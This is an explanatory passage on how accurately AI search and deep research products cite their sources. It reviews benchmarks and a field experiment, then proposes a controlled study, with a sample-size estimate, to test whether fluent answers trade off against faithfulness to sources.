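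Other tests have found better results. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks found citation accuracy between 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark built from requests that people had made to Perplexity, citation quality and factual accuracy were the systems' weakest areas, and the best system reached only 65% and 68%. This could be because developers have put less work into citations, not because accurate citation conflicts with the other qualities DRACO measures.

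Few users will notice whether an answer is well supported. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Google's summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. People who don't open the sources judge an answer by how it reads, so a fluent answer with poor support can earn a high utility rating. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents have made fluent reports easy to produce, so checking them is now the bottleneck. It proposes judging agents by whether each key claim links to specific evidence that a reader can check with little effort.

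### An experiment that could decide it

None of these studies of 2025 and 2026 products had people both rate an answer's fluency and check whether its sources support it, so they can't show whether fluency and faithfulness conflict. The controlled experiments vary one thing at a time, but they used PaLM, GPT-4 or small open-weight models, not these products.

A better test would give several current models the same questions and passages, and ask each for answers under increasingly strict rules, as Worledge and colleagues did. Separate groups of people would rate fluency, rate utility, and check the claims against the passages, because someone who has just found a false citation is likely to mark the prose down too. Some of the utility raters should learn which claims were wrong before scoring. If free writing has a smaller advantage among these raters, part of its advantage came from claims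 that users should not have believed.

The passages would also have to vary, with the full answer to some questions, part of the answer to others, and nothing useful for the rest. If faithfulness reduces utility only when the passages lack the full answer, the loss comes from retrieval. If it reduces utility even when they contain the full answer, the loss would come from grounding itself, and the results would show whether it shrinks in stronger models.

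The test would need to be fairly large, because differences in fluency are small. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a difference of 0.1 points with 80% probability takes about 1,000 answers per method, or fewer if every method answers the same questions. Aksitov and colleagues used 100 conversations and Worledge and colleagues used 480 questions, so both could easily have missed a loss of fluency that small.
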